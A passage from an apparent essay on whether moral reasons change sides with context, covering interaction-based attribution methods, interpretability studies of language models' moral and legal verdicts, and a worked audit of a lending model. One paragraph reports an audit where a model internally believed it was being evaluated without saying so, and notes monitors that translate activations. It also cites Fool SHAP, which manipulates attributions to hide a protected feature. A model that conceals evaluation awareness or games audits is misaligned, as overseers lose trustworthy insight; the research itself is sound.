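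"Reversed" has a narrower meaning here than polarity reversal. It compares a feature's effect in one case with its average effect across the population, whereas polarity reversal is a difference between any two contexts. In the admissions formula, gender is "reversed" for the woman rejected by department d = 1, because its effect is +1 alone and −1 in context. But if we explain the decision itself, gender has an effect only in context, so it is "amplified" for her and for every other applicant, even though being a woman leads to rejection in one department and admission in the other. An auditor would have to compare the signs of the in-context effects across applicants to find that reversal.

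Cancellation can also hide a feature. For the letting agent's student with a good guarantor and a good income, being a student has standalone and in-context effects of zero, so it is labelled "inactive". Oh also reports the average size of the interaction effect before positive and negative values cancel. For this student it is 1/4, so the feature is relevant.

### How well the labels performed

Oh's method was slightly worse than existing indices at finding interactions, and Oh does not claim that it is better. Oh fitted random forests, boosted trees and neural networks to noisy data from formulas with known interactions, ranked the pairs of features by score, and counted how many of the top pairs really interacted. The share was 86–91% for Oh's pair scores and 94–95% for k-SII. TreeSHAP interaction values, which are exact Shapley interaction scores for tree models, reached 91%.

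The next test was whether the labels identified how a feature acted. Oh took the right answers from the formulas. For reversal, the formula was 2x₁ − 3x₁x₂ with x₂ above 0.8, which is the pleasure example with a highly sadistic source. The comparison methods used the same labels but worked them out from interaction scores:

| Method | Reversed | Gated | Redundant | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
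| Oh's four model runs | 100% | 76% | 74% | 86–88% |
| k-SII, feature and pair scores only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 49–50% |
| k-SII, plus the sign of the remaining features' scores | 100% | 73% | 89% | 88–91% |
| TreeSHAP, feature and pair scores only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| TreeSHAP, plus the sign of the remaining features' scores | 40% | 78% | 73% | 80–81% |

A feature's own score and its pair score are enough to identify a clear reversal, so Oh's method is unnecessary for that. The labels add more for telling gating from redundancy, but k-SII did equally well there once Oh supplied the scores of the remaining features.

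The 40% is probably so low because Oh's TreeSHAP variants use a feature's total attribution in place of its in-context effect. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) splits each pair's interaction equally between its two features, so this total is the feature's ordinary SHAP value. In the pleasure formula, the Shapley value changes sign only when x₂ passes 5/6, and even for the greatest possible pleasure it stays below the default threshold until x₂ passes about 0.9. The variants would therefore miss many real reversals. One with a stricter rule for redundancy also found only 40% of them.

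Reversals were harder to recognise in a test with a wider range of cases. Oh found that the labels for the fitted models matched the labels for the true formulas 95% of the time, but for random forests the method recovered only 80% of the reversed cases, the lowest share for any label. The earlier test may have been easier because its cases lay well beyond x₂ = 2/3, where the effect changes sign.

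Agreement depended heavily on the threshold, rising from only 60–70% at a hundredth of the standard deviation to 97% at a fifth. A large threshold can hide a reversal, though, so higher agreement doesn't make a fifth the better choice. In the pleasure example, the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.52. Pleasure's in-context effect in the mostly sadistic act is −0.1, which exceeds in size the default threshold of 0.052 (a tenth of the standard deviation) but not a threshold of 0.104 (a fifth). Doubling the threshold changes the label from "reversed" to "gated" for the same model and act.

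Real data has no correct labels to check against, so Oh tested whether the labels added information to SHAP values. Oh explained random forests for medical charges, wine quality, house prices and bicycle hire, and kept only the firm labels other than "inactive". Among pairs of entries with nearly equal SHAP values, 45–57% had different labels, depending on the dataset. For example, alcohol had SHAP values of 0.170 and 0.175 in two wines, but it acted on its own in one, while other features amplified it in the other.

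An interaction effect can change sign without the reason changing sides, as the model of medical charges shows. For smokers, smoking had a standalone effect of about $18,800 on the predicted charge. Its interaction effect averaged +$7,198 for smokers with a body mass index of 30 or more, and −$8,804 for those below 30. Adding the two effects shows that smoking raised the predicted charge in both groups, by roughly $26,000 in the first and $10,000 in the second.

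All these results come from one study of tables with at most 226 features, and the accuracy figures depend on formulas that Oh wrote. Nobody has tested whether the labels help people predict what a model will do. Each label also describes the influence of all the other features together, so finding which feature is responsible takes a further search. Oh suggests shortlisting the features with the largest interaction effects and scoring pairs only among those. When ten interacting features were hidden among as many as 200, a shortlist of 12 included all ten.

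### Gating and disablers, reversal and polarity

Gating resembles what Dancy calls disabling. Suppose a model recommends returning a book if the reader borrowed it from someone who had not stolen it. For a book borrowed from a thief, borrowing has a positive standalone effect but no in-context effect, and the theft lowers the output, so borrowing is labeled "gated". Borrowing would get the same label if an enabler were missing or an attenuator had only weakened the reason. An auditor has to check the in-context effect to see whether the reason still has any force.

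The comparison fails for the theft. Dancy holds that a disabler is not a reason on the other side, but in this model the theft has a negative effect, just as a reason against returning the book would. Testing a case in which the reader never borrowed the book can distinguish the two. In that case the theft has no effect on the output, whereas an independent reason against returning the book would still lower the output.

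A redundant reason is not a disabled one. When a gift would both keep a promise and be kind, most people would say the promise is still a reason to give, although removing it would change nothing. If an explanation included only the promise's effect in this context, which is zero, the promise would look disabled.

The label "reversed" matches a change in polarity only loosely. In Lechler's example of the two bars, folk music would get this label even though the people choosing a bar count it as a drawback throughout. The label correctly describes how the totals change but does not identify the reasons behind them.

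### One reason that reverses, or two that do not

The same doubt applies to the pleasure formula, f = 2a − 3ab. A holist can read it as a(2 − 3b), in which pleasure is one reason whose weight depends on its source. The weight is 2 when none of the pleasure comes from pain and falls to −1 when all of it does. An atomist can read the formula as two reasons that never change sides. Pleasure, a, counts in favour with a fixed weight of 2, and cruel pleasure, ab, counts against with a fixed weight of 3.

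For the act with a = 0.9 and b = 0.75, raising a from the average of 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the rating by 0.1. The holist gives the extra 0.4 of pleasure a weight of −0.25. The atomist says that the extra pleasure adds 0.8 but also brings 0.3 more cruel pleasure, which takes away 0.9. The two accounts agree about every change to a and b because they are the same function written in two ways, so testing more acts cannot separate them.

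Atomists can also disagree with each other about how to read the formula. It also equals 2p − q, where p is innocent pleasure and q is cruel pleasure. In this version cruel pleasure has a weight of only −1, because it no longer has to cancel a positive weight for pleasure in general. We can't tell from the ratings whether cruel pleasure counts 3 against an act that also gets a credit of 2 for pleasure, or 1 against an act that gets no such credit.

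Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, prove a general result of this kind about moral theories. They describe a theory by the properties it treats as relevant and by a ranking of sets of those properties. The theory is atomistic if adding the same properties to two sets never changes which of them ranks higher. Suppose a theory ranks an act with pleasure above one without it, but ranks a cruel act with pleasure below a cruel act without it. Adding cruelty to both sets reverses their order, so the theory is holistic.

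They then convert holistic theories into atomistic ones that permit exactly the same acts, by replacing the original properties with complete combinations of them. Each act now has just one relevant property, such as "pleasure and cruelty" or "cruelty without pleasure", and the new theory ranks these combinations as the old one did. Each combination is complete, so nothing can be added to either side to change the order. They compare this with underdetermination in science, where rival theories can fit all the same observations.

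Dietrich and List still argue that holism and atomism differ in substance once we settle which properties are admissible, for instance because they are natural, simple or salient to people. They consider many of these converted theories artificial. If only the amount of pleasure and its source are admissible, no additive rule reproduces the pleasure formula, and the ratings do show that the model is holistic in those terms. But that restriction is hard to defend here, because cruel pleasure is a familiar idea, and ordinary English has the word "sadism" for the disposition to take it.

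Outputs can still show how much atomists and holists each have to assume. If pleasure changed sides only when it came from pain, an atomist would need just one composite reason. If it also changed sides when it was undeserved, or when getting it broke a promise, the atomist would need more composites. Each would occur in fewer cases, a worry the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Price. But a holist would have to list the same circumstances as conditions.

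### Looking inside the model

Two programs with the same outputs can compute them differently. One program might multiply a by b to get cruel pleasure, and then subtract three times the result from 2a. Another might first compute the weight 2 − 3b, and then multiply it by a. A researcher who can open the programs can tell them apart by running one act and copying in an intermediate result from another:

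| Program | Result copied from the act (0.5, 1) | Rating of the act (0.9, 0.75) after the copy |
|---|---|---|
| computes cruel pleasure | cruel pleasure of 0.5 | 1.8 − 1.5 = 0.3 |
| computes a weight for pleasure | weight of −1 | 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9 |

Without the copying, both programs return −0.225. The test is easy here because we know where each program stores its intermediate result. In a neural network, researchers have to search for that location, and their freedom in choosing it can allow more than one account to fit.

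In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) use the exclusive-or, the simplest function in which a feature changes sides, to demonstrate the problem. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute it, then used copying tests to compare the network with two candidate algorithms. Both algorithms passed perfectly, each at several places in the network. Starting from the network instead of a candidate algorithm also failed to give a single explanation, because many parts of the network could compute the exclusive-or alone, and one part could have several consistent interpretations.

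These networks were small enough to search exhaustively, which is impossible for a large language model. A larger network might allow fewer rival explanations, but that would be hard to establish. Researchers usually test only a few candidate algorithms, so a perfect match for one does not rule out others. Méloux and colleagues suggest either setting stricter criteria or no longer requiring a unique explanation and instead judging explanations by how well they help researchers predict and control the model.

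Another approach is to use a sparse autoencoder to look for an internal feature that represents cruel pleasure. The autoencoder approximates a model's internal state as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary, but the items depend on the dictionary's size. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) describes an item for base64, a way of writing data as text, that splits into separate items for letters, digits and encoded characters in a larger dictionary. An item for pleasure might split into innocent and cruel pleasure in the same way. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning "cannot help splitting hierarchies", so the split might come from the autoencoder rather than the model.

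Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, they prove that if a model builds its internal states from a few basic features at a time, and those features occur in rich enough combinations, there is only one efficient dictionary. Someone with a tiny vocabulary who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk might invent the word "sidewalktree", but would need separate words to describe a tree elsewhere. Likewise, separate concepts for pleasure and cruelty would be useful to a model that had been trained on examples of each without the other. In their experiments on two models that turn text into vectors, about 70% of the items in a dictionary of roughly 4,000 had matches in every larger dictionary they trained, up to 131,072 items.

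The theory predicts that large dictionaries contain both broad features and their narrower subtypes, so a dictionary could contain an item for cruel pleasure. Finding that item would not show how the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, makes the general point that such features describe internal states in isolation, and that explaining behaviour requires tracing how components act on one another. An item for cruel pleasure could be active whenever the input is about sadism and still have no effect on the rating.

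The item might also respond to something simpler than its name suggests. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) looked for components that change the moral answers of 14 language models. They compared moral phrases with phrases about prudence, manners, taste and evidence, and tested each phrase with and without the word "morally". The dictionary items that seemed moral responded mostly to that word. The attention heads they found, which carry information between words, mattered as much for the other kinds of judgment as for moral ones. Without the comparison phrases, they could have mistaken both the items and the heads for components specific to moral judgment.

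A search for cruel pleasure would need similar controls: innocent pleasure, cruelty that nobody enjoys, and sadistic enjoyment described without words like "cruel". If a component passed all of them, and copying it between acts changed the ratings as the atomist's formula predicts, that would be good evidence that the model computes cruel pleasure and counts it against an act. A holist could accept the finding and still say that the component combines a reason, pleasure, with the circumstance that reverses it. Dancy makes a similar claim about a freely made promise, where he counts only the promise as the reason. The atomist and the holist would then disagree only about what should be called a reason, and no measurement of the model bears on that.

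## Moral and legal judgments made by language models

People think well of someone who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves, but not of someone who always pays off debts before buying food for their children. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) compared ratings of the two descriptions by people and by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The average human rating fell from 2.56 for the first description to −0.32 for the second, while the model's rating rose slightly, from 3.7 to 3.81.

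Paying debts first seems to change sides for people but not for GPT-4o-mini. Two descriptions can't establish that, because hungry children might lower the rating whatever the parent does about debts. To test this, raters would also have to judge someone who puts purchases before debts and someone who puts the children's food before debts. Newer models may respond differently.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, cite a 2022 study of exceptions to moral rules by Jin and colleagues, in which models failed to apply rules flexibly in new situations. In 2023, Rao and colleagues collected circumstances that make an everyday action more or less acceptable. Sauter and Schirmer tested context more systematically by writing up to three altered versions of each of 302 dilemmas in which there is some reason to break a moral rule, such as whether to kill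 a gang's leader to save hostages. One version spells out the benefits of breaking the rule, another describes the suffering vividly, and the third replaces strangers with family or friends.

Most of the 22 models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule in the altered versions. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, relationships shifted answers by an average of 12 points, emotion by 11 and consequences by 8, whereas most models responded most strongly to consequences. Context therefore affects these judgments, but each version adds only one consideration, so the results can't show whether vivid suffering counts differently when the victim is a relative. Reversals in single dilemmas would also be hard to detect, because the models answered each version only 60 times. If the answers are almost evenly divided, the difference between two versions has a standard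 error of about 9 points.

### Average marginal component effects

A factorial vignette study varies several factors at once, so researchers can compare a factor's effect in different contexts. The best-known example is the Moral Machine, in which people choose whom a driverless car should spare. It collected 39.61 million choices from 2.3 million people, according to *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026). Researchers have since put similar dilemmas to language models. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) used 10,000 scenarios that varied nine factors, including age, social status, species and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

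These studies usually report an average marginal component effect, or AMCE, for each factor. As *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it, this is the average change in the probability of a choice when one factor moves from a reference level to another, over the joint distribution of the other factors. In symbols,

AMCE = Σ over contexts c of Pr(c) × [Y(new level, c) − Y(reference level, c)]

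where Y is the probability of the choice. For people, the AMCE of youth was 0.49, so being young rather than old raised the chance of being spared by 49 percentage points on average.

Suppose an apology raises the probability that a model acquits a defendant from 0.4 to 0.7 if he has tried to make amends, but lowers it from 0.7 to 0.4 if he has not. When the two contexts are equally common, the average marginal component effect (AMCE) of an apology is ½(0.3) + ½(−0.3) = 0. If the defendant has tried to make amends in 80% of the vignettes, the AMCE for the same model is 0.8(0.3) + 0.2(−0.3) = +0.18.

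*Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) explains an AMCE of 0 as "no systematic effect on the decision". That would describe the apology poorly, since it has a large and perfectly regular effect in each context. The sign of an AMCE can also mislead. If a factor has an effect of +0.1 in 70% of contexts and −0.3 in the other 30%, its AMCE is −0.02, although it usually counts in favour. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) similarly warns that an average across people can have the opposite sign from the majority's preference, because some people care more than others.

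Researchers can avoid the cancellation by calculating a conditional AMCE, which *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) describes as the effect of a factor with chosen other factors held fixed. For the apology, the conditional AMCEs are +0.3 with amends and −0.3 without. The nine Moral Machine factors make 36 pairs, so researchers can feasibly check them all wherever both factors vary together. But *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment* summarises each model by nine averages and measures their distance from the nine human averages. Two models could match people equally well on that measure and still respond to combinations in opposite ways.

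### Studies that vary factors together

Most large factorial studies of language models don't vary the factors needed to test whether a reason changes sides with context. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) collected 972,000 responses from nine models under 36 conditions per item. The conditions differ in the hints they give about the answer, such as whether a hint appeals to authority or to the majority and whether it is helpful or misleading, but the moral considerations in each case stay the same.

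*Value Entanglement* (2026) crossed three levels of moral value with four levels of grammatical quality or economic value. For Mistral Small 4 and Mistral Medium 3.1, the moral level affected ratings of grammar, but none of the eight tests found a significant interaction. With 68 items in each set, the tests could have missed a modest interaction. A non-significant interaction is not evidence that the interaction is negligible, so *Do job seekers value procedure* used a separate equivalence test. There was also little reason to expect bad grammar to turn a wrong act into a right one.

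In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) studied considerations that could plausibly change sides. Wu used GPT-5.4 to write 500 criminal cases, which a practising lawyer reviewed. Twenty models then played 12 jurors each, whose political views ranged from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, and gave more than 400,000 verdicts. Each juror decided a case with and without a statement from the defendant. A legal expert had scored the possible charges from 0 (not guilty) to 15 (most severe).

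| Study | What varied | Size | Evidence on combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauter and Schirmer | consequences, emotion, relationships, one at a time | 22 models, 302 dilemmas | none |
| *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* | nine Moral Machine factors | 10,000 scenarios | one average per factor |
| *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* | hints about the answer | 9 models, 972,000 responses | combinations of hints only |
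| *Value Entanglement* | moral value with grammar or economic value | 68 items per set | no significant interaction in the two Mistral models |
| Wu | defendant's statement and background, juror's politics | 20 models, 500 cases | opposite effects of background; mixed evidence on remorse and emotion |

On average, the statement made verdicts harsher in 15 of the 20 models. Some of these averages combine changes in both directions. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average increased by only 0.05 points, but the statement made 7.4% of verdicts more lenient and 7.0% harsher. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since the models' outputs were slightly random.

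The clearest reversal concerns the defendant's background. Each case had two versions with the same facts and evidence, one with a defendant who fitted a common stereotype and one with a defendant who didn't. Before hearing any statement, simulated jurors whose politics matched the stereotypical defendant's background were more lenient towards that defendant than towards the other, while jurors with opposite politics were harsher. Nearly all the models showed this pattern.

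An average over all jurors would mix the two effects. Wu kept them apart by multiplying a score for the background's political appeal by a score for the juror's politics. The product, "background fit", represents the interaction as a single feature, as desert did for virtue and happiness. The prompts told the models to judge as people with opposing views, so the researcher partly requested the reversal. The result doesn't show that a model would reverse its treatment of a background when judging without an assigned viewpoint.

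### Remorse with and without emotion

The juror-based explanation does not apply to Wu's evidence on remorse and emotion, but this evidence is weaker. The lawyer rated each statement from 1 to 5 for emotional force and for remorse. Wu then used regression to predict how much the statement reduced the verdict's severity. The first regression used emotion, remorse and background fit as separate terms, and the second added every product of the three.

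In the larger regression, eight of the 20 models had a significantly negative coefficient for emotion and a significantly positive one for the interaction between emotion and remorse. Wu concludes that emotion or remorse alone can backfire, while the two together tend to lead to leniency. This would be a reversal of the kind holists describe, with remorse determining whether emotion counts for or against leniency.

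The coefficients don't quite establish that the effect of emotion changes sign with remorse. As Wu's formula is written, the coefficient for emotion describes its effect when remorse is rated 0, but the lowest possible rating is 1. Whether the effect changes sign between 1 and 5 depends on the averages and spreads of the ratings. GPT-5.5 had coefficients of −2.79 for emotion and +4.69 for the product of emotion and remorse. If both ratings averaged 3 with a standard deviation of 1 and were unrelated, then for a neutral background more emotion would make the verdict harsher when remorse was rated 1 or 2, and more lenient when it was 3 or higher.

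Wu also rated remorse and emotion instead of assigning them at random. A statement that sounds remorseful may differ from others in many ways, such as how much it admits. To test the interaction directly, a researcher would have to write four versions of the same statement, with remorse, emotion, both, or neither.

A test of whether a reason changes sides should look for a change of sign as well as a significant interaction. When a verdict is already almost certain, a further consideration changes its probability less than it would in an open case. This can create an interaction even if the model simply adds up the considerations and then converts the total into a probability. But it can't reverse an effect, because a higher total always gives a higher probability.

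### Interaction scores for legal text

*Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024), from Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, applied interaction scores to legal judgments by four models, two of them specialised in law. The group replaced phrases in a case with neutral values and recorded the model's log-odds for a verdict. It then wrote the result as a sum of two kinds of terms. An AND term counts only when all the phrases in a set are present, and an OR term counts when at least one is. If a set's AND term is I and the part of the output assigned to AND terms is v, then

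I(S) = Σ over all T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

For two phrases, this is the second-order difference with all other phrases masked. The group chose the division between AND and OR terms that minimized their total size.

Two senior lawyers picked ten informative phrases from each case. Sixteen legal experts and volunteers then labelled each phrase as relevant to the verdict, irrelevant, or forbidden, usually because it described somebody else's conduct. An AND term counted as reliable if its set had at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden ones. An OR term was reliable in proportion to its share of relevant phrases.

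By this standard, less than half of the total interaction strength was reliable, even when the verdict was correct. In one case, Andy bites Charlie and injures him slightly, and Bob then kills Charlie with a shovel. In SaulLM, a legal model, the score for convicting Andy of assault included +0.33 for "bit" and +0.47 for "slightly injured", but also +0.93 for "with a shovel" and −1.04 for "death". Only 41.5% of the interaction strength was reliable.

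The terms reproduce the output for all 1,024 ways of masking ten phrases. But 1,024 AND terms can reproduce any 1,024 numbers, so this match is not evidence that the model reasons in these steps. The fact that most of the terms are close to zero is more informative.

The labels may also overstate how much is wrong. Suppose "death" alone lowers Andy's assault score by 1, because it suggests a homicide, and adding "Bob hit" restores the score, because the death is then Bob's doing. If "Bob hit" has no effect alone, the terms are −1 for "death" and +1 for the pair. Both terms count as unreliable because they contain forbidden phrases. But they cancel in the complete case, where the model correctly ignores what Bob did. Zhang's group found that over 60% of interaction effects cancelled out and took this as a sign of ambiguity in the judgment. Some of the cancellation could come from the model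 using context to correct a first association.

Directly replacing a person's occupation in the text gives stronger evidence of a fault. In a case where Andy was the victim of a robbery, SaulLM's verdict was "Robbery" when he was a judge, a lawyer or a policeman, but "Not mentioned" when he was a volunteer or a programmer.

Zhang's group measured cancellation among all the terms, not whether a given phrase helped in one context and hurt in another. There is even less evidence for moral text, although Kang and colleagues applied SPEX to one trolley problem. Computing power is no longer the main obstacle, since the method of Thies and colleagues can handle thousands of features, but no published study seems to have used an interaction score to show a moral consideration changing sides in a language model.

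### Why words are poor units for reasons

Another rewording in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* changes a single letter, so that a person who cuts off an elder's beard "to shame him" instead does it "to shave him". The word makes a moral difference only because of the rest of the sentence, and deleting it would leave a fragment that describes neither act.

The same reason can also appear in several places. If a defendant says "I am sorry" and later "I deeply regret it", deleting either phrase may leave the verdict unchanged, because the other still expresses remorse. An interaction score would then correctly show that the phrases substitute for each other, but it would not measure how remorse combines with other reasons.

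Wording can produce an apparent change of sign. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) estimated a "stance" component of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers at −0.14 with one set of questions and +0.04 with a mirrored set. The difference between the two estimates was statistically detectable, but the second was not clearly different from zero. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) kept the moral conflict the same and found that both how the story was told and how the question was asked could affect whether the model blamed the narrator.

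A concept-level feature is a consideration, such as remorse, that a researcher can add, remove or replace by rewriting the whole description. The rewrite must keep the other considerations unchanged, which is difficult. When Sauter and Schirmer replace hostages with "your family", they intend to change only the relationship, but the new version may also be more emotional. They had GPT-4o write the variations, told it to keep the actions, outcomes and number of people fixed, and reviewed the results by hand.

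*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) took similar precautions when it expanded a set of moral vignettes. Its prompts defined the intended moral concept, excluded related ones and varied the social setting, and experts checked the results. Liga and colleagues had annotators rate how moral their phrases were on a scale from 0 to 3. The moral phrases averaged 2.8 and the comparison phrases 0.2, so the two sets differed as intended.

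Any of the interaction indices can score a case's concept-level features. With ten concepts, an exact score needs 1,024 coherent versions of the case, or 61,440 model runs if each version is repeated 60 times, as in Sauter and Schirmer's work. Choosing the concepts in advance also limits what the scores can show. *Discerning What Matters* (2025), which drew some of its cases from Rao and colleagues' work, asks whether vignettes that already pick out the relevant features distort assessments of moral competence. A model may weigh remorse sensibly when a vignette states it plainly but miss it in a long transcript.

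### Reasons that models state

A language model can also explain its verdict in words, for example "His apology counts against him because he had denied everything until then." Unlike a signed score, this explanation gives the circumstance that made the apology count against him. In Wu's study, some simulated jurors gave explanations of this kind, treating remorse as an admission of guilt. But Wu prompted the models to give the justification before the verdict and had them redo verdicts that didn't match their justifications, so the agreement between the two is no evidence that the stated reasons produced the verdict.

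Researchers test such explanations by changing the input. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) inserts a piece of information into a prompt and checks whether the decision changes and whether the explanation mentions the insertion. An explanation is faithful if it mentions the information when, and only when, the decision changed. The method then uses the results as a reward to train the model. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) instead compares each concept's causal effect on the answer with the probability that an explanation will cite that concept as having had an effect.

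Neither definition covers polarity, which is the side a reason supports. Suppose adding remorse to a case changes the verdict from not guilty to guilty, and the explanation reads "guilty, despite his remorse". This explanation meets the first definition because it mentions a factor that changed the decision, but it wrongly presents the remorse as a reason against a guilty verdict.

Counterfactual explanations come closer to testing whether a reason counts for or against a judgment, because the model has to edit the input so that its own decision changes. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models more often produced edits that changed their decisions. Prompting with rationales made the edits smaller and more like the evidence people would pick, but less faithful. An explanation that people find convincing may therefore be less accurate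 about how the model reached its decision.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers helped people predict the models' answers to altered questions, though how much they helped depended on the kind of alteration. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), however, argues that such explanations are unlikely to come from real introspection, that asking for one may change the model's decision, and that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit them.

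There is also evidence that a model's verdict can change while its stated reasons stay much the same. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) added irrelevant material to posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The verdicts shifted, but the average moral content of the explanations typically changed by less than 2%. Individual explanations may have changed more than the average, but a reader would still have had little chance of learning from them that the added material had affected the verdict.

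If the apology sentence is accurate, removing the apology should make the verdict more lenient, and the apology should no longer count against the defendant if he had not denied everything. None of these studies reports testing both predictions. Until someone does, a model's ability to write "because, in this context" is not evidence that its verdicts depend on context in that way.

Models' stated reasons may also be getting less complete. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. An alternative to relying on stated reasons is to translate a model's internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe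 an internal state in words and another to reconstruct the state from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed that the model sometimes believed it was being evaluated when its output didn't mention this.

The training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful description, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods. According to Lindsey, by December 2026 Anthropic was using monitors based on such translations in production but did not consider them reliable enough to be its main safeguard. Nobody seems to have tested whether the translations can show a moral consideration changing sides. To check a description such as "the apology sounds insincere", researchers would need to remove the apology and the earlier denials each in turn, as they would to check the model's own explanation.

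## Auditing decisions that rest on contested values

An auditor usually has to decide whether a specific claim about a model is true, such as "changing jobs did not cost you this loan". Suppose a lender's model scores applicants from 0 to 100, and the lender approves anyone with 60 or more. (The lender, its applicants and all the figures about them are invented.) A woman who works part time changed jobs in the past year for higher pay. She scores 58, and the lender refuses her. The auditor runs the model on her file and on three altered copies:

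| | Same job all year | Changed jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Full time | 70 | 76 |
| Part time | 66 | 58 (her actual file) |

A job change adds 6 points to the applicant's score if she works full time and subtracts 8 if she works part time. The lender explains its refusals with Shapley values, and it compares her file with a full-time version that has no job change. Her score is 12 points lower than that version's, and the method divides this difference between the two factors. The job change gets −1, the average of +6 and −8. Part-time hours subtract 4 points without the job change and 18 with it, so they get the average, −11.

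### Claims that scores can and cannot support

An auditor can certify that the two scores account for the 12-point difference between the applicant and the reference. The auditor can also use scores to disprove a claim that the model ignores a feature, because any exact, nonzero interventional score proves that the model responds to the feature for some combination of values, though that combination may not occur in practice.

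A score near zero does not prove that a feature had no influence. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials by Liu and colleagues, who concluded that eligibility rules with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the trial's overall survival result. That inference is unsafe because gender also scored zero in the admissions formula that rejected every woman in one department. A company may also want a protected feature to have a small score. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* cites a method called Fool SHAP, which shrinks that score through its choice of reference sample.

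A score also cannot clear the lender of treating men and women differently if sex is not among the model's inputs, because the model may respond to something correlated with sex instead. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies of this kind, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

The attribution scores are also poor advice. Without the job change, the woman would have scored 66 and got the loan, although the change's attribution of −1 suggests that it hardly mattered. She would also have got the loan by working full time, with a score of 76. And we can't infer from her −1 that a job change always hurts or that it never matters much, since the same change adds 6 points to the full-time version of her file.

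Comparing scores over time is also risky. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that any two different scores can come from models that behave identically near the case. If the score for part-time hours falls from −11 to −4 after an update, the lender may have changed how the model treats part-time workers, or only how the model treats the reference.

Whether the model weighs hours and job changes acceptably is a further matter, which depends on what a lender may count against people.

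### An audit of the job-change effect

The auditor first writes down a question that running the model can answer: how does a job change in the past year affect the score of someone whose file is otherwise the same? The reference is then the same file without the job change, so the auditor doesn't need to average over unrelated applicants or divide a total among features. Writing the question down before seeing any results stops the lender from choosing a convenient reference later.

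The auditor then has to define features that match the suspected reasons. The lender's files contain no entry for "changed jobs", but they record months with the current employer, the start date and whether the applicant is on probation. To test the effect of a job change, the auditor has to alter all three entries together. Otherwise the model would be scoring a contradictory record, such as one for an applicant who started last month and has worked there for nine years. The test therefore measures the combined effect of the three entries.

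Next, the auditor identifies contexts that might reverse the effect. A move to better pay may suggest good prospects and a move to worse pay may suggest trouble, so the auditor separates these two groups of applicants. More women than men work part time, so the auditor also separates applicants by hours. The auditor decides in advance that effects under 3 points are too small to matter, because they rarely change a decision at this lender.

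The auditor draws 625 real files and runs each one twice, with and without a job change:

| Context | Files | Average effect of a job change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| full time, pay rose | 400 | +6 | +5 to +7 |
| full time, pay fell | 100 | −12 | −14 to −10 |
| part time, pay rose | 100 | −8 | −10 to −6 |
| part time, pay fell | 25 | −10 | −14 to −6 |

The intervals account for the chance of having drawn unusual files, assuming that effects within each context have a standard deviation of 10 points. This model always returns the same score for the same file. If the auditor were testing a language model whose scores varied between runs, they would have to repeat each run.

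Every interval lies entirely above +3 points or entirely below −3, so the reversal between the first context and the others is well established. The average over all 625 files is only +0.24, which an auditor could easily report as "no effect". To show that an effect is negligible, the auditor would need an interval wholly between −3 and +3 in each context. An interval from −5 to +1 would not settle whether the effect is negligible.

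In the first row, a job change raises the score by an average of 6 points, but it lowers the score in 104 of the 400 files. The auditor calculates interaction scores between the job change and each of the other 18 features, and the largest is with age. When the auditor separates the files by age, the average effect is +9 for the 320 applicants under 62 and −6 for the 80 who are older.

Picking the largest interaction from 18 pairs tends to overestimate it, and it may be only noise. The auditor therefore draws 80 new files of older applicants and runs the model on them. The effect is now −5, with an interval from −6.8 to −3.2, so the auditor reports this context along with the four chosen beforehand. The auditor can leave out the interaction score, which was used only to find a context to test.

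### What direct queries miss

Direct queries did better than attribution here because the auditor wanted to know the model's output for two particular files, and running the model on both gives the answer. Bilodeau and colleagues say complete attributions are weak because they have to add up to a total and depend on a reference that may be far from the case being explained.

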